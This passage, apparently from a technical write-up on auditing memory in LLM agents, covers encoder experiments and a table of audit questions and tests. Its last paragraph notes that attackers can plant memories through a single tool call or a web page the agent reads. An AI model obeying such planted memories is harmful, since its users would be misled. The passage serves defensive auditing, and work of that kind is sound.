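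The shares also depend on which models the researcher includes. One very poor encoder would inflate the encoder's share, so the researcher should include only models that a developer might realistically choose. The experiment should test personal facts, detailed records and general lessons separately, because readers seem to depend on them to different degrees. A large encoder effect would show that the choice of encoder matters, but it would not show that anyone can explain how the encoder works.

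### Questions for an audit

Someone auditing a particular agent usually has a narrower question, and the question determines which component to inspect.

| Question | Component to inspect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Why was this memory retrieved? | Encoder and similarity formula, plus any query rewriting or reranking | Recompute the score, then change words or features and search again |
| What can never be retrieved? | Encoder and store together | Run many realistic requests and list the memories that never appear |
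| Why was it obeyed? | Reader and its prompt | Remove or rewrite the memory and replay the action several times |
| Who wrote it? | Writer and the store's records | Follow the memory back to the original event and compare them |

In the second question, "never" has to mean "not for any request that people might plausibly make", because if all embeddings have length 1, using a stored memory's own vector as the query would rank that memory first, apart from exact duplicates. But no query can retrieve a fact that the writer left out.

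Memories can come from attackers as well as from the agent's own language model acting on what its user said. Pan and colleagues cite attacks that plant a memory through a single tool call or a web page the agent reads. A planted memory can match a request perfectly, so an auditor needs a record of where each memory came from.
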